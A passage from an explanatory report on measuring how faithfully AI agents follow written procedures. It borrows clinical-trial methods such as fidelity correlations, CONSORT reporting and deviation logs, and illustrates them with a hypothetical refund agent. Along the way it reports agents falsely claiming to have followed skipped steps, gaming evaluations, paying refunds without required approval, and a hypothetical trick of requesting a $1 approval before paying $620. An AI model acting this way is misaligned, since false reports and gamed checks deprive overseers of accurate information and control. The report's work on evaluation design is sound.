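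*Length.* HANDBOOK.md has by far the longest procedures, but it doesn't compare pass rates on short and long handbooks. Some of the difficulty comes from the number of criteria. An agent that met each of 13 criteria 95% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 51% of tasks, which is close to the current best score. AgentLTL's check of whole sequences is demanding for the same reason.

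The gap between wide and deep procedures in SOP-Maze suggests that choosing among many similar options is harder than following a long sequence of steps. For the shop, a list of 40 return reasons, each with its own rule, could cause more errors than eight steps in a row.

Agents skip more steps when they can reach the answer without them. Compliance rose when Shin removed the batch tool, and the largest shortcuts nearly disappeared when Schabert and Peters gave agents one step at a time.

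The same runs can get different scores depending on what is measured. CXBench's runs score 69% when only the result counts and 14% when the process counts too. In Huang and colleagues' payment workflow, the task-success score did not reflect the skipped confirmations. A final-state score such as HANDBOOK.md's would probably fall if it also required the agent to have opened every document it relied on.

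### Which failures persist in stronger models

HANDBOOK.md provides the clearest evidence of progress, because Surge AI has run successive versions of the same models on it:

| Model | July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 21.9% (version 4.8) | 52.3% (version 5.5) |
| Claude Sonnet | 10.4% (4.6) | 47.7% (5.5) |
| Claude Fable | 36.2% (5) | 47.1% (5.1) |
| Grok | 15.8% (4.5) | 44.0% (4.7) |
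| Muse Spark | 13.5% (1.1) | 33.9% (1.3) |

These are large gains for a few months, but some may come from training on the test itself, since Surge AI has published all the tasks in a form developers can train on. Newer versions aren't always better. In July, Gemini 3.6 Flash passed 5.0% of runs, while its predecessor, Gemini 3.5 Flash, passed 11.2%. General ability is also a poor guide. Okamoto and colleagues found that neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of their training predicted which models would obey the purchasing rule.

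The November scores don't show which of the four patterns has become rarer. An agent could have learned to open every lab report and still obey a vice-president who lacks authority. Models of different generations have deferred in this way. Some gave in to persuasive users in SOPBench's first tests, and GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal over a year later. However, nobody has given the newest models exactly the same cases.

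There is better evidence that skipped checks and false reports persist. Shin found older models claiming to have followed steps they had skipped, and Smyth and colleagues found much the same in recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

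## Whether higher fidelity brings better results

If a procedure is a means to a result, following it more closely should improve the result. Clinical researchers usually test this by correlating fidelity scores with outcomes. A correlation of 1 or −1 means fidelity predicts the outcome perfectly, and 0 means the two have no linear relationship. The squared correlation is the share of the variation in outcomes that fidelity statistically accounts for.

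### Evidence from psychotherapy

Fixsen (2025), in *Fidelity, not adaptation, is essential for implementation*, explains the 0.70 standard mentioned earlier by noting that a fidelity measure that correlates this strongly with outcomes accounts for about half the variation in them. He gives two examples that fall short of this standard. In a study of therapy for insomnia, the correlation was 0.30, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. In a family therapy programme for young offenders, fidelity correlated with reoffending at −0.61. Of the youths whose therapists were in the top fifth for fidelity, 8% reoffended, compared with 34% for the bottom fifth.

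The insomnia figure is very uncertain. In *Measuring fidelity of brief cognitive behavior therapy for insomnia*, Cross, McCarten and colleagues (2024) coded recordings from only 23 patients, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6. The link they describe as significant is between adherence and reduced depression.

The family-therapy figure probably comes from comparing the average results of the 25 therapists. Across individual youths, a gap between 8% and 34% corresponds to a correlation of only about −0.2. Averages correlate more strongly because averaging reduces the effect of the other things that influence whether a particular youth reoffends.

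Three meta-analyses pool many such studies. *Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome* (Webb, DeRubeis and Barber, 2010) covered mainly adults, *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis* (Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar, 2019) covered children and adolescents, and *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (Power, Noble and colleagues, 2022) covered adults. Asterisks mark statistically significant correlations.

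| Meta-analysis | Adherence | Competence | Combined measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.07 | – |
| Collyer and colleagues | 0.10* | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Power and colleagues, most studies | 0.06 | 0.17* | 0.15* |
| Power and colleagues, studies that allow for differences between therapists | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.23* |

All of these average correlations are well below 0.70. The largest accounts for about 5% of the variation in outcomes and is based on three samples. Collyer and colleagues' correlation for adherence accounts for just under 1%, and it could disappear if many unfavourable results went unpublished.

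Some individual studies found much stronger links, mostly for competence. In *Treatment specific competence predicts outcome in cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder*, competence accounted for 48% of the variation in the main outcome. The researchers built their competence measure for this therapy, and separate raters judged competence and outcome. *A randomized controlled dismantling trial of post-workshop consultation strategies to increase effectiveness* cites a pilot correlation of 0.79 between competence in the first session of therapy for post-traumatic stress and improvement. The p-value of 0.02 implies that the pilot had only about eight patients.

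### Why the correlations are weak

Fidelity can't predict differences in outcomes if it hardly varies. In *Adherence, Competence, and Alliance as Predictors of Long-term Outcomes*, a study of anxious young people, every therapist's average was above the minimum for adequate delivery. Power and colleagues point out that clinical trials train and supervise therapists to reduce this variation, so the correlation between fidelity and outcomes could be stronger in ordinary care.

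The relationship between fidelity and results may also be nonlinear. Collyer and colleagues cite a review suggesting that fidelity beyond 60% to 80% brings little further benefit. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* describes a study by Branson and colleagues that found no linear effect of competence, although the most competent tenth of therapists had the best outcomes and the least competent tenth had the worst.

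Poor measures weaken correlations too. In *Psychometric Properties of the Norwegian Version*, a study of a widely used rating scale, the scores for adherence and competence correlated at 0.97, so the scale barely distinguished the two. Overall, the scale didn't predict outcomes. In two-thirds of the studies that Collyer and colleagues reviewed, the fidelity measure was at risk of bias, usually because the therapist, supervisor or client had filled it in.

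A patient's progress can also affect how closely the therapist follows the manual. A therapist whose patient isn't improving may abandon the manual, which would make fidelity look more helpful than it is, or follow it more strictly, which would have the opposite effect. Collyer and colleagues cite a study in which strict adherence was associated with worse results for poorly motivated clients and made no difference for motivated ones.

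Finally, some steps may have no effect or do harm. In a study of group counselling for young people, also cited by Collyer and colleagues, encouragement reduced anxiety, but challenging the participants made aggression and school results worse. A single adherence score would average the two steps and hide this difference.

A weak correlation is therefore compatible with a useless procedure, and also with a useful one that nearly everyone followed.

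### Strict delivery or adaptation

Because it is unclear which steps matter, people have long disagreed about whether practitioners should adapt treatments to local conditions. Fixsen opposes what Chambers (2023) called a "science of adaptation" because he thinks it leaves thousands of users to finish work that the developers should have done. He wants developers to test a treatment with about five users at a time and revise both the treatment and its fidelity measure after each round, so that useful adaptations become part of the treatment. In India's smallpox campaign, search teams visited 140,000 villages in one state in a month using a standard protocol that included methods for respecting local customs.

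In *Anticipating Changes That May Affect Intervention Fidelity*, a guide for trials in ordinary healthcare, Tuzzio, Larson and colleagues tell researchers to expect changes during a trial, such as staff leaving, software changing and new clinical guidelines appearing. They advise monitoring the parts of a treatment vulnerable to such changes and knowing in advance which core functions nobody should modify.

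Fixsen also lets users vary non-essential components, so the two sides are closer than his title suggests. They disagree mainly about who should work out the changes, and when. Fixsen's position is strongest when developers know which components are essential. By his own 0.70 test, they seem to know this for few therapies. But a clinic that adapts a treatment without recording its changes won't learn which components are essential either.

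Researchers can record adaptations without treating them all as failures. In the post-traumatic stress trial, raters score adherence and competence on seven-point scales and separately code any modifications the therapist made. Wiltsey Stirman and colleagues (2015), whom Fixsen cites, distinguish modifications that are consistent with fidelity from those that are not. For a refund agent, explaining the amount in simpler words before asking for confirmation is consistent with fidelity, but asking for confirmation after paying is not.

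### Changing the plan and measuring the result

Researchers can vary an agent's instructions and repeat the same tasks, which is much harder to do with therapists. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues did this in *From Plan to Action* (2026), using 21,120 runs in which four models tried to fix software bugs. The standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the code and check the fix.

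Their compliance score is the cube root of the product of three numbers: the share of phases the agent covered, the share in the right order, and a number that falls below 1 if the agent adds phases. An agent that only finds the code and fixes it scores ∛(0.5 × 0.5 × 1), or 0.63.

With the standard plan, successful runs were significantly more compliant than failed ones for two models, Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1. For DeepSeek-V3, the difference could easily be due to chance. For GPT-5 mini, failed runs were slightly more compliant, though this could also be due to chance. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones, so harder bugs raised its compliance and lowered its success rate. An evaluator who compared only compliant and non-compliant runs might conclude that the plan was useless or harmful.

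Changing the plan is a better test, because each version faces the same bugs:

| Change to the plan | Effect on bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Remove the plan | Fewer for all four models |
| Leave out the reproduction test | Fewer for all four models |
| Leave out the final check | Far fewer for GPT-5 mini, slightly fewer for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Also run existing tests at the start and end | Slightly fewer for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, a larger drop for DeepSeek-V3 |
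| Fix the code before reproducing the bug | Moderately fewer for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, almost no change for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Repeat the standard plan every five steps | More for all four models |

Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan leads to worse results than no plan. DeepSeek-R1's results are weak evidence for this, because in several settings its failures were mostly tool calls written in the wrong format.

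The experiment changed the instructions, but agents didn't always follow them. Devstral-small, for instance, kept reproducing bugs first even when told to do so later. Reminders improved every model's success but raised compliance only for DeepSeek-V3, so the plan didn't help only by raising compliance. A reminder may help an agent concentrate on the bug even if it performs the same phases as before.

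Each model also fixed between four and 16 bugs without the plan that it failed to fix with it, even after repeated runs to rule out chance. In the cases that Liu and colleagues inspected, the agent with the plan had written a faulty reproduction test and then kept trying to pass it. They suspect that some of the fixes without a plan came from memorised solutions.

In AgentLTL's benchmark of artificial procedures, Elkoussy and Perez found a correlation of 0.60 between compliance and accuracy. It rose to 0.73 when a program blocked violations and warned the agent. Both correlations use averages for 84 combinations of model and task template, so, like the family-therapy figure, they are probably higher than correlations across single runs would be. Hard templates may also lower both scores.

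Software can also enforce the procedure. *PolicyGuide* (2026) turns a company's policy into a workflow and stops the agent from changing a customer's account until it has completed the required steps. On telecom tasks, where the policy most resembles a workflow, this raised the score from 0.19 to 0.61.

With full enforcement, however, the result depends on whether the rules are right. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) compares several ways of holding an agent to the current state of a project. When software blocked any booking that contradicted that state, weak and strong agents scored about the same. The score then measured only whether the software had the state right, not whether the agent obeyed it.

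Higher fidelity can therefore make results worse. Agents that trusted SOP-Bench's faulty barcode tool got wrong answers because they followed the procedure. One-step delivery lowered the accuracy of Schabert and Peters' three larger models by 2.5 to 4.7 points, with particularly large losses in a branching task that required looking ahead. A test may not reveal a fault in the procedure. *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (2026), which concerns voice agents for debt collection, warns that if one faulty procedure generates both the training and the test, an agent can score perfectly while violating the intended behaviour.

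Whether fidelity deserves its own score depends on why the owner wants each step. The shop wants the calculator call because it makes the refund more accurate, and could drop the step if experiments showed that agents were just as accurate without it. The supervisor's approval, like the bank's notice, matters for its own sake, so a weak correlation between fidelity and results is no reason to stop measuring it. A perfect correlation would make a separate score unnecessary, because every deviation would already show in the result.

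### When the approval system is down

Suppose the agent has completed the first five steps of the $620 refund when the approval system returns an error. The agent tries again and gets the same error, so it doesn't pay the refund. It tells the customer that the refund needs an approval it can't get at the moment, writes a case note and hands the case to a colleague.

The shop could score this run in three ways:

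| Score | Reasoning | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | The customer didn't get her refund | Finishing, and under raw success even paying without approval |
| Compliant non-completion | The agent made no unapproved payment | Stopping, whether or not it was necessary |
| Justified deviation | The approval is missing, for a good reason | Stopping for a good reason and reporting it |

The differences matter more over many runs. If three agents are each given 100 refunds above $500, the approval system might be down for 20 of them. One agent hands over those 20 and completes the rest. A second pays the 20 without approval. A third hands over the 20 and another 30 that it could have completed. Every refund the agents pay is for the right amount.

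| | Hands over during outages | Pays during outages | Hands over too often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw success | 80 | 100 | 50 |
| Gated success | 80 | 80 | 50 |
| Compliant, if every handover counts as compliant | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Compliant or justified, if someone checks the reason | 100 | 80 | 70 |

Raw success gives the highest score to the agent that breaks the rule. Gated success gives that agent the same score as the one that stops, so an agent trained on it would have no reason to stop rather than break the rule. Counting every handover as compliant corrects this but gives full marks to an agent that hands over half its work. Only the measure in the last row ranks the three agents sensibly on conduct. The shop still needs to track gated success as well, because a justified handover doesn't complete the refund.

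The refund procedure doesn't mention outages, so step 6 still applies and the missing approval is an omission caused by a tool. "Justified deviation" is therefore the right label for now. The shop could add a rule that if the approval system fails twice, the agent tells the customer and hands the case over. An agent that did this in later tests would be following the procedure, and its run would be a compliant non-completion. Cao and colleagues found a similar gap in the benchmark they studied, where some task definitions left out legitimate paths. Before counting a departure as a failure, an evaluator should check whether the procedure fails to cover the situation.

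### When a departure counts as justified

The following conditions combine clinical practice with the needs of agent evaluation. They are not a published standard.

- The reason existed when the agent acted, appears in the record, and prevented the step or made it unsafe. An approval system that returned two errors qualifies, but one that was merely slow doesn't.
- The agent stayed within its authority. It may decline to pay, but it can't waive the supervisor's approval.
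- The agent promptly and accurately told someone who could act on the problem.
- Someone who doesn't know how the case ended judges the departure, using criteria fixed before the runs.

If an agent pays during the outage because the customer needs the money that evening, it meets the first condition and could meet the third by telling a supervisor. It still fails the second, whatever the supervisor says afterwards.

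The blood-pressure trial described earlier is a useful model. Its committee judged 19 of 94 potential deviations justified. Lauzier and colleagues recommend that a central committee make such judgements, ideally without knowing which treatment the patient received. The shop can blind the judge as it does other raters, but the judge also needs to see what the agent told people about the deviation.

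If a developer trained an agent on a score that forgave justified deviations, the agent might learn to write better justifications instead of following the procedure. Language models are good at writing plausible reasons, and in the toner study they usually mentioned the rule they were about to break.

The conditions limit this risk because the evidence has to come from the tools rather than the agent's account. The shop should also check the approval system's records, since an agent could cause an error by sending a malformed request. A justified deviation should stay in the total so that readers can see how much the allowance changed the result. In the blood-pressure trial, readers can use either 94 or 75.

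Some judgements will remain difficult, such as how many times an agent should retry before giving up. If two raters often disagree on them, the shop should count every departure as a deviation, publish the causes, and write clearer rules before the next test.

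## Reporting deviations in a benchmark

Once the shop has scored its agent, it has to report the results in a form that others can check. Drug companies already do this for clinical trials. Galuchie and colleagues recommend that a trial's final report summarise the important deviations by type and discuss how they affected participants' safety or the interpretation of the results. The report should also state how many participants had data left out of an analysis because of these deviations.

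*Evaluating the efficacy and safety of GKT137831 in adults* (De Livera, Reutens and colleagues, 2020) set out the tables for a trial's results before any results were available. The trial compares a kidney drug with a placebo in people with type 1 diabetes. For each arm, the tables will give the number and percentage of participants with important and non-important deviations, and the types of deviation. The percentages are out of everyone randomly assigned to that arm, including people who never took a capsule. Leaving those people out could make an arm that many participants abandoned seem to have few deviations.

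Such a summary draws on a log of individual deviations. In the acupuncture trial, Zhao and colleagues record each deviation's date, reason, corrective action and assessed impact. They classify all deviations before finalising the data for analysis.

### What CONSORT asks for

Most medical journals want trial reports to follow CONSORT, a checklist that Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, revised to 30 items. Five of them bear directly on fidelity:

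| Item | What a trial report should include | Counterpart in an agent benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Where to find the data and the statistical code | Access to the records and checkers |
| 10 | Important changes after the trial began, with reasons | Changes to the test after the first run |
| 13 | The treatment, in enough detail to repeat it | The written procedure and the agent's other instructions |
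| 22 | How many people were assigned, treated as intended and analysed, with reasons for losses | How many runs the evaluator planned, repeated, excluded and scored |
| 24a | The treatment as actually given, including fidelity | The agent's deviations |

Item 24a is new in the 2025 version and draws partly on TIDieR, an older checklist for describing treatments. Together, items 13 and 24a let readers compare the planned treatment with the one actually given.

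Researchers often describe the comparison group poorly. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a review of 214 paediatric trials in which the new treatment scored 8.45 on average on the TIDieR checklist and standard care only 5.81. An evaluator who compares new instructions with old ones should therefore publish both in full. The same document advises defining exactly who is in each analysis and avoiding labels such as "per protocol". In an agent benchmark, "valid runs" would be equally unhelpful unless the evaluator explains what made the other runs invalid.

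### The agent's deviations and the evaluators'

Evaluators can also deviate from their own test plan, for instance by changing a setting or repeating some runs. CONSORT has separate items for how the intervention was delivered (24a) and for changes to the trial (10), but evaluators following a benchmark's rules can end up classifying an agent's deviation as a technical problem.

*Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li et al., 2026) gave coding agents 12 hours to improve scientific machine-learning models and told them to save the best version. If an agent saved no usable version, the study repeated the whole run. This is reasonable for measuring how much agents can improve the models. In a test of fidelity, however, an agent that saves no usable version has left out a required step, and repeating the run removes that omission from the results.

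The opposite mistake is to blame the agent for a fault in the test. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) asked a coding agent whether it would stop, but limited its answers to eight tokens. The agent wrote out its thoughts first and reached the limit before stating a decision, so only three of 439 answers were usable. It would have been wrong to report the rest as refusals to answer.

In *Async-RBench* (2026), a run that fails the task or exhausts its budget still counts. The evaluators repeat a run only if a documented infrastructure fault made it impossible to score, and they keep the task, model and settings the same. Each planned run contributes one valid score, so nobody can pick the best of several attempts.

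Some cases still need judgement. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) includes email tasks in which the danger appears only after the agent writes to someone. If the agent never writes, the evaluators treat this as the agent's own outcome and don't repeat the run. They do exclude the affected part of a run when the simulated user made a mistake. An audit of all 1,910 exchanges found that 11% of the simulated user's decisions were wrong.

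### Three papers that list their own deviations

*Scientific Agents* (Kassis, 2026) tested whether a model answers better with a long description of a scientific profession than with a one-line prompt. The paper lists seven departures from its plan, including extra retries, a substituted setting and corrections to the program that reads answers.

The retries mattered most. On one set of 1,200 questions, the short prompt lost 335 answers to technical failures at the model's provider, while the long prompt lost only 14. With each failure counted as a wrong answer, the long prompt led by 71.6% to 54.0%. After retries, it led by only 72.2% to 71.4%. Both pairs of scores are useful, because the first shows what a user without retries would have received and the second shows how well the model answered.

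Kassis also ran longer tasks in which the agent analysed biological data under a limit on tokens and time. Runs that hit a limit before answering scored zero. In the first round, the agent solved 60% of the problems with the short prompt and 48% with the long one. Among the runs that finished, it solved about 88% with either prompt. Excluding the runs that hit a limit would have hidden the difference, even though the long prompt probably caused some of them to hit it by using tokens on every turn.

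Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, studied whether agents stop using a search tool that has stopped giving useful results. They number six deviations from their plan and explain the likely effect of most. For example, one group of runs allowed 8,192 new tokens per step instead of the planned 2,048, but only 25 of 7,141 outputs exceeded the planned limit. They also include a table of every registered test and its outcome. One test of Claude Sonnet 5 just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051), and they list it as a failure.

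Some of the team's agents copied a template into their answers, and the team repaired those answers with a fixed procedure. One comparison failed with the raw answers but passed with the repaired ones. The team kept the raw answers as the main result and marked the repaired ones, so readers can see that the choice affected that comparison.

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested whether two agents that share a model tend to fail on the same tasks. They disclose that they chose the main statistic for one hypothesis after seeing the data. This is a more serious deviation than a longer token limit, because it lets researchers choose whichever statistic favours their hypothesis. They reduce the problem by publishing all five statistics for every comparison, including the one they had registered. The registered statistic leads to the same main conclusion.

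Two of Bhardwaj and colleagues' additional groups also ended up with fewer runs than planned. In one group, they scored 1,901 of 2,000 runs and lost the remaining 99 to connection errors unrelated to the results. In the second group, the losses were selective, so the researchers treat its result only as a rough indication.

A list of deviations is more informative if it shows what the evaluators knew when they made each change. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), a study of model raters, dates every change and notes whether it came before the data or after a first analysis. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) reports two changes that the researchers made after seeing pilot data. In one, they dropped a planned experiment on another company's agent because the failure they were studying occurred in none of 120 pilot runs. They had set a stopping rule for this case in advance,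 but still reported the change so that readers wouldn't mistake the final design for the original.

Excluded tasks need to be reported with the same care. *SkillJuror* (2026), which compares ways of organising an agent's instructions, left out six of 88 tasks before the main runs. Some needed outside accounts that the evaluators couldn't rely on. Another had more than 100,000 tokens of baseline material, which would have dominated the cost estimates. That reason is defensible, but the results therefore provide little evidence about tasks with very long instructions, where organisation may matter most.

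Truncated outputs can also pass unnoticed. In *Specification Before Generation* (2026), a study of generated code, 16 of 500 outputs broke off early. Some of the checking programs couldn't read the incomplete files and reported no faults in them. The researchers found the problem after depositing their data. They kept the files in the dataset, listed them and repeated the analysis without the affected pairs.

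### A table for 100 refund runs

Suppose, with invented results, that the shop tests its agent on 100 different refund requests, one run each. All the customers are genuine, and 90 of their orders are eligible. Of these, 30 qualify for a refund above $500. The simulated customers and supervisors agree whenever the agent properly asks them.

| Step | Applicable runs | Omitted | Wrong order | Wrong content | Forbidden act | Cannot be judged | Important deviations |
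|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Authenticate | 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 1 |
| 2. Open the order | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Check eligibility | 100 | 2 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 2 |
| 4. Calculate | 90 | 2 | 0 | 3 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Get confirmation | 90 | 2 | 7 | 0 | – | 4 | 9 |
| 6. Get approval | 30 | 5 | 1 | 0 | – | 0 | 6 |
| 7. Issue the refund | 90 | 3 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 8. Write a case note | 100 | 10 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
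| Refund of an ineligible order | 10 | – | – | – | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The rate in each row uses *Applicable runs* as its denominator. The agent failed to get a proper approval in six runs, which is 6% of all runs but 20% of those that needed one. Because only 30 runs needed approval, the 95% confidence interval for the 20% rate is wide, from 10% to 37%.

*Omitted* and *wrong order* are separate categories because they may need different remedies. In seven runs, the agent asked for confirmation only after paying (*wrong order*), so it apparently knew about the step. In two, it never asked (*omitted*). *Wrong content* covers three refunds calculated from the wrong figures, all too small. *Forbidden act* covers payments to two customers after the eligibility check had returned "no".

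*Cannot be judged* shows four runs whose messages were lost, leaving no evidence about the confirmation. *Important deviations* counts failures of critical steps and serious forbidden acts, using the list the shop fixed beforehand. The column adds up to 20, but only 18 runs had an important deviation, because two runs had both a late confirmation and no approval and were counted twice.

The table of steps can't show how deviations and results coincided, so the report also needs this one:

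| | Correct result | Wrong result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No important deviation | 72 | 6 | 78 |
| Important deviation | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| Cannot be judged | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| **Total** | 92 | 8 | 100 |

In the eight wrong results, the agent refunded two ineligible orders, miscalculated three refunds and never issued three others. The correct result for an ineligible order is no refund.

| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval |
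|---|---|---|
| Raw success | 92% | 85% to 96% |
| Gated success, if the four unclear runs fail | 72% | 63% to 80% |
| Gated success, if the four unclear runs pass | 76% | 67% to 83% |

The intervals account for chance variation in which requests came up and how the agent handled them, but not for raters' mistakes. They also assume that the runs are independent. If the shop had run 20 requests five times each, the true uncertainty would probably be larger than the intervals show, because an agent tends to repeat its behaviour on the same request. A shop comparing two agents should publish all three tables for each.

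The shop's own deviations belong in a separate log. The one below combines the fields that Zhao and colleagues use with a note of what the evaluators had already seen:

| Date | What happened | Reason | Results already seen? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The shop repeated three runs | The order database was down before the agent started | No | Three attempts replaced, none scored |
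| 4 March | The harness lost the messages from four runs | The disk was full | No | Gated success is 72% to 76% |
| 9 March | The shop decided that "sounds good" counts as a confirmation | The checklist had no similar example | Yes | Gated success is at least 72%, instead of 70% |

The last change may be sensible, but the shop made it after seeing the results, and it raised the score. Giving both figures lets readers decide how much the change matters.

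### What else a reader needs

| What to report | Example for the refund test |
|---|---|
| Version of the procedure | Version 3, printed in full |
| Scoring rule and date fixed | Four critical steps and the list of forbidden acts, fixed on 1 March |
| Rater accuracy | People confirmed all nine bad confirmations that the model rater flagged |
| Audit coverage | People also read 30 of the 77 confirmations it had cleared, and found no errors |
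| Sensitivity to the rule | Gated success is 62% if minor deviations also disqualify a run, and 77% if late confirmations don't |
| Missing records | Four runs, scored both ways |
| Access to records | Simulated conversations and checkers published, 20 requests held back |

How much readers can trust the date a plan was fixed depends on the evidence for it. Kassis fixed the plan about 35 minutes before the first main run, but the evidence is a timestamp on a local file, which was added to version control the next morning. Zhang and colleagues kept their plan in a document they could add to but not change, though they didn't deposit it with an outside registry. An outside registry would give readers stronger evidence for the date.

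Audit coverage shows how much the clean results can be trusted. In the refund test, 47 of the cleared confirmations remain unread, and up to about five of them could be bad. Zhong and colleagues had one model audit their runs for cheating, then had three other agents re-audit half of each agent's runs, and all the verdicts agreed. The auditors could still all have missed the same kinds of cheating, so it helps that they also caught every known case from a pilot study and that people checked a sample of the clean runs.

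### Guidance for AI evaluations

The teams behind the agent studies described here wrote their own rules for repeating runs, excluding tasks and handling missing scores, so one team may repeat a run that another would count as a failure. Software engineering conferences do have guidance for Registered Reports, which are studies that reviewers assess before the results exist. *Specification Before Generation* follows this guidance voluntarily and reports that, under it, authors should document all their deviations in one section.

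That guidance covers CONSORT's item 10 but not item 24a. Someone could follow it, list every change to the test and still not report which steps the agent skipped. The rerun rule in *Async-RBench* has the same limit, because it covers which runs count but not what the agent did in them. A benchmark of procedural fidelity needs to report both changes to the test and the agent's deviations from the procedure.

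A shared checklist would probably help, although the evidence from medicine isn't conclusive. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 16,604 trials in which journals that endorsed CONSORT had more complete reporting on 25 of 27 items, but those journals may also have had better authors or stricter editors. More complete reporting also doesn't necessarily mean a better study. CONSORT isn't meant for rating a trial's quality, and a benchmark with a full set of tables can still have a badly written procedure.

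### Releasing the records

The best way to let readers check a fidelity score is to give them the records. Shao and colleagues, who audit finished runs for shortcuts, keep what another person needs to repeat a judgement. For each tool call, they record the command or request, the files or addresses it touched, the time if available and a pointer to the original log. They also keep the submitted work and the grader's output.

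Kassis released none of the evaluation records and says readers can't audit the results without them. The private archive is also incomplete, with full records for 412 of the 420 longer runs. The paper reports the number of gaps and the conditions they fall under, so readers at least know how much is missing.

Real customers' records contain private data. CONSORT calls for a statement of where readers can get de-identified data, but conversations are harder to anonymise than spreadsheets. A customer may say she is returning a cot because of a miscarriage, and her neighbours could recognise her from that without her name. Simulated customers avoid this problem. For real ones, the shop could publish the tables and checkers and let an independent auditor read the records under a confidentiality agreement. It could also publish a hash of each record, a short code that changes if anyone alters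 the file, so the auditor can verify that the records are original.

Published records can also spoil a test, because the record of a successful run contains the solution. Shao and colleagues describe a task whose best solution was already public. The agent submitted that solution, with no sign in the record that it had searched for one, and received full marks. Releasing complete records would make a solution to every solved task public. Benchmark developers can instead release the records of retired tasks and keep a set of current tasks private.

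Finally, developers may train agents on the published checks. Trials have a milder version of this problem, and Galuchie and colleagues advise training clinic staff on the protocol but not on the plan for classifying deviations. The shop can likewise give the agent the whole procedure without the checklist. Keeping the checks out of the agent's reach during a run is also sensible. In the pilot by Zhong and colleagues, agents worked directly in the original research code and gamed the evaluation on five of 12 tasks. After the team cleaned up the code, hid the test data and had a separate agent do the scoring, the audits found no gaming, though it's unclear which change was responsible.

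Such training does the most harm when the checks are weak. If a check tests only whether the agent called the approval tool, the agent may learn to request approval for $1 and then pay $620. The shop can look for this by comparing scores on the published requests with scores on the 20 it held back, and by having people read some of the runs that pass.
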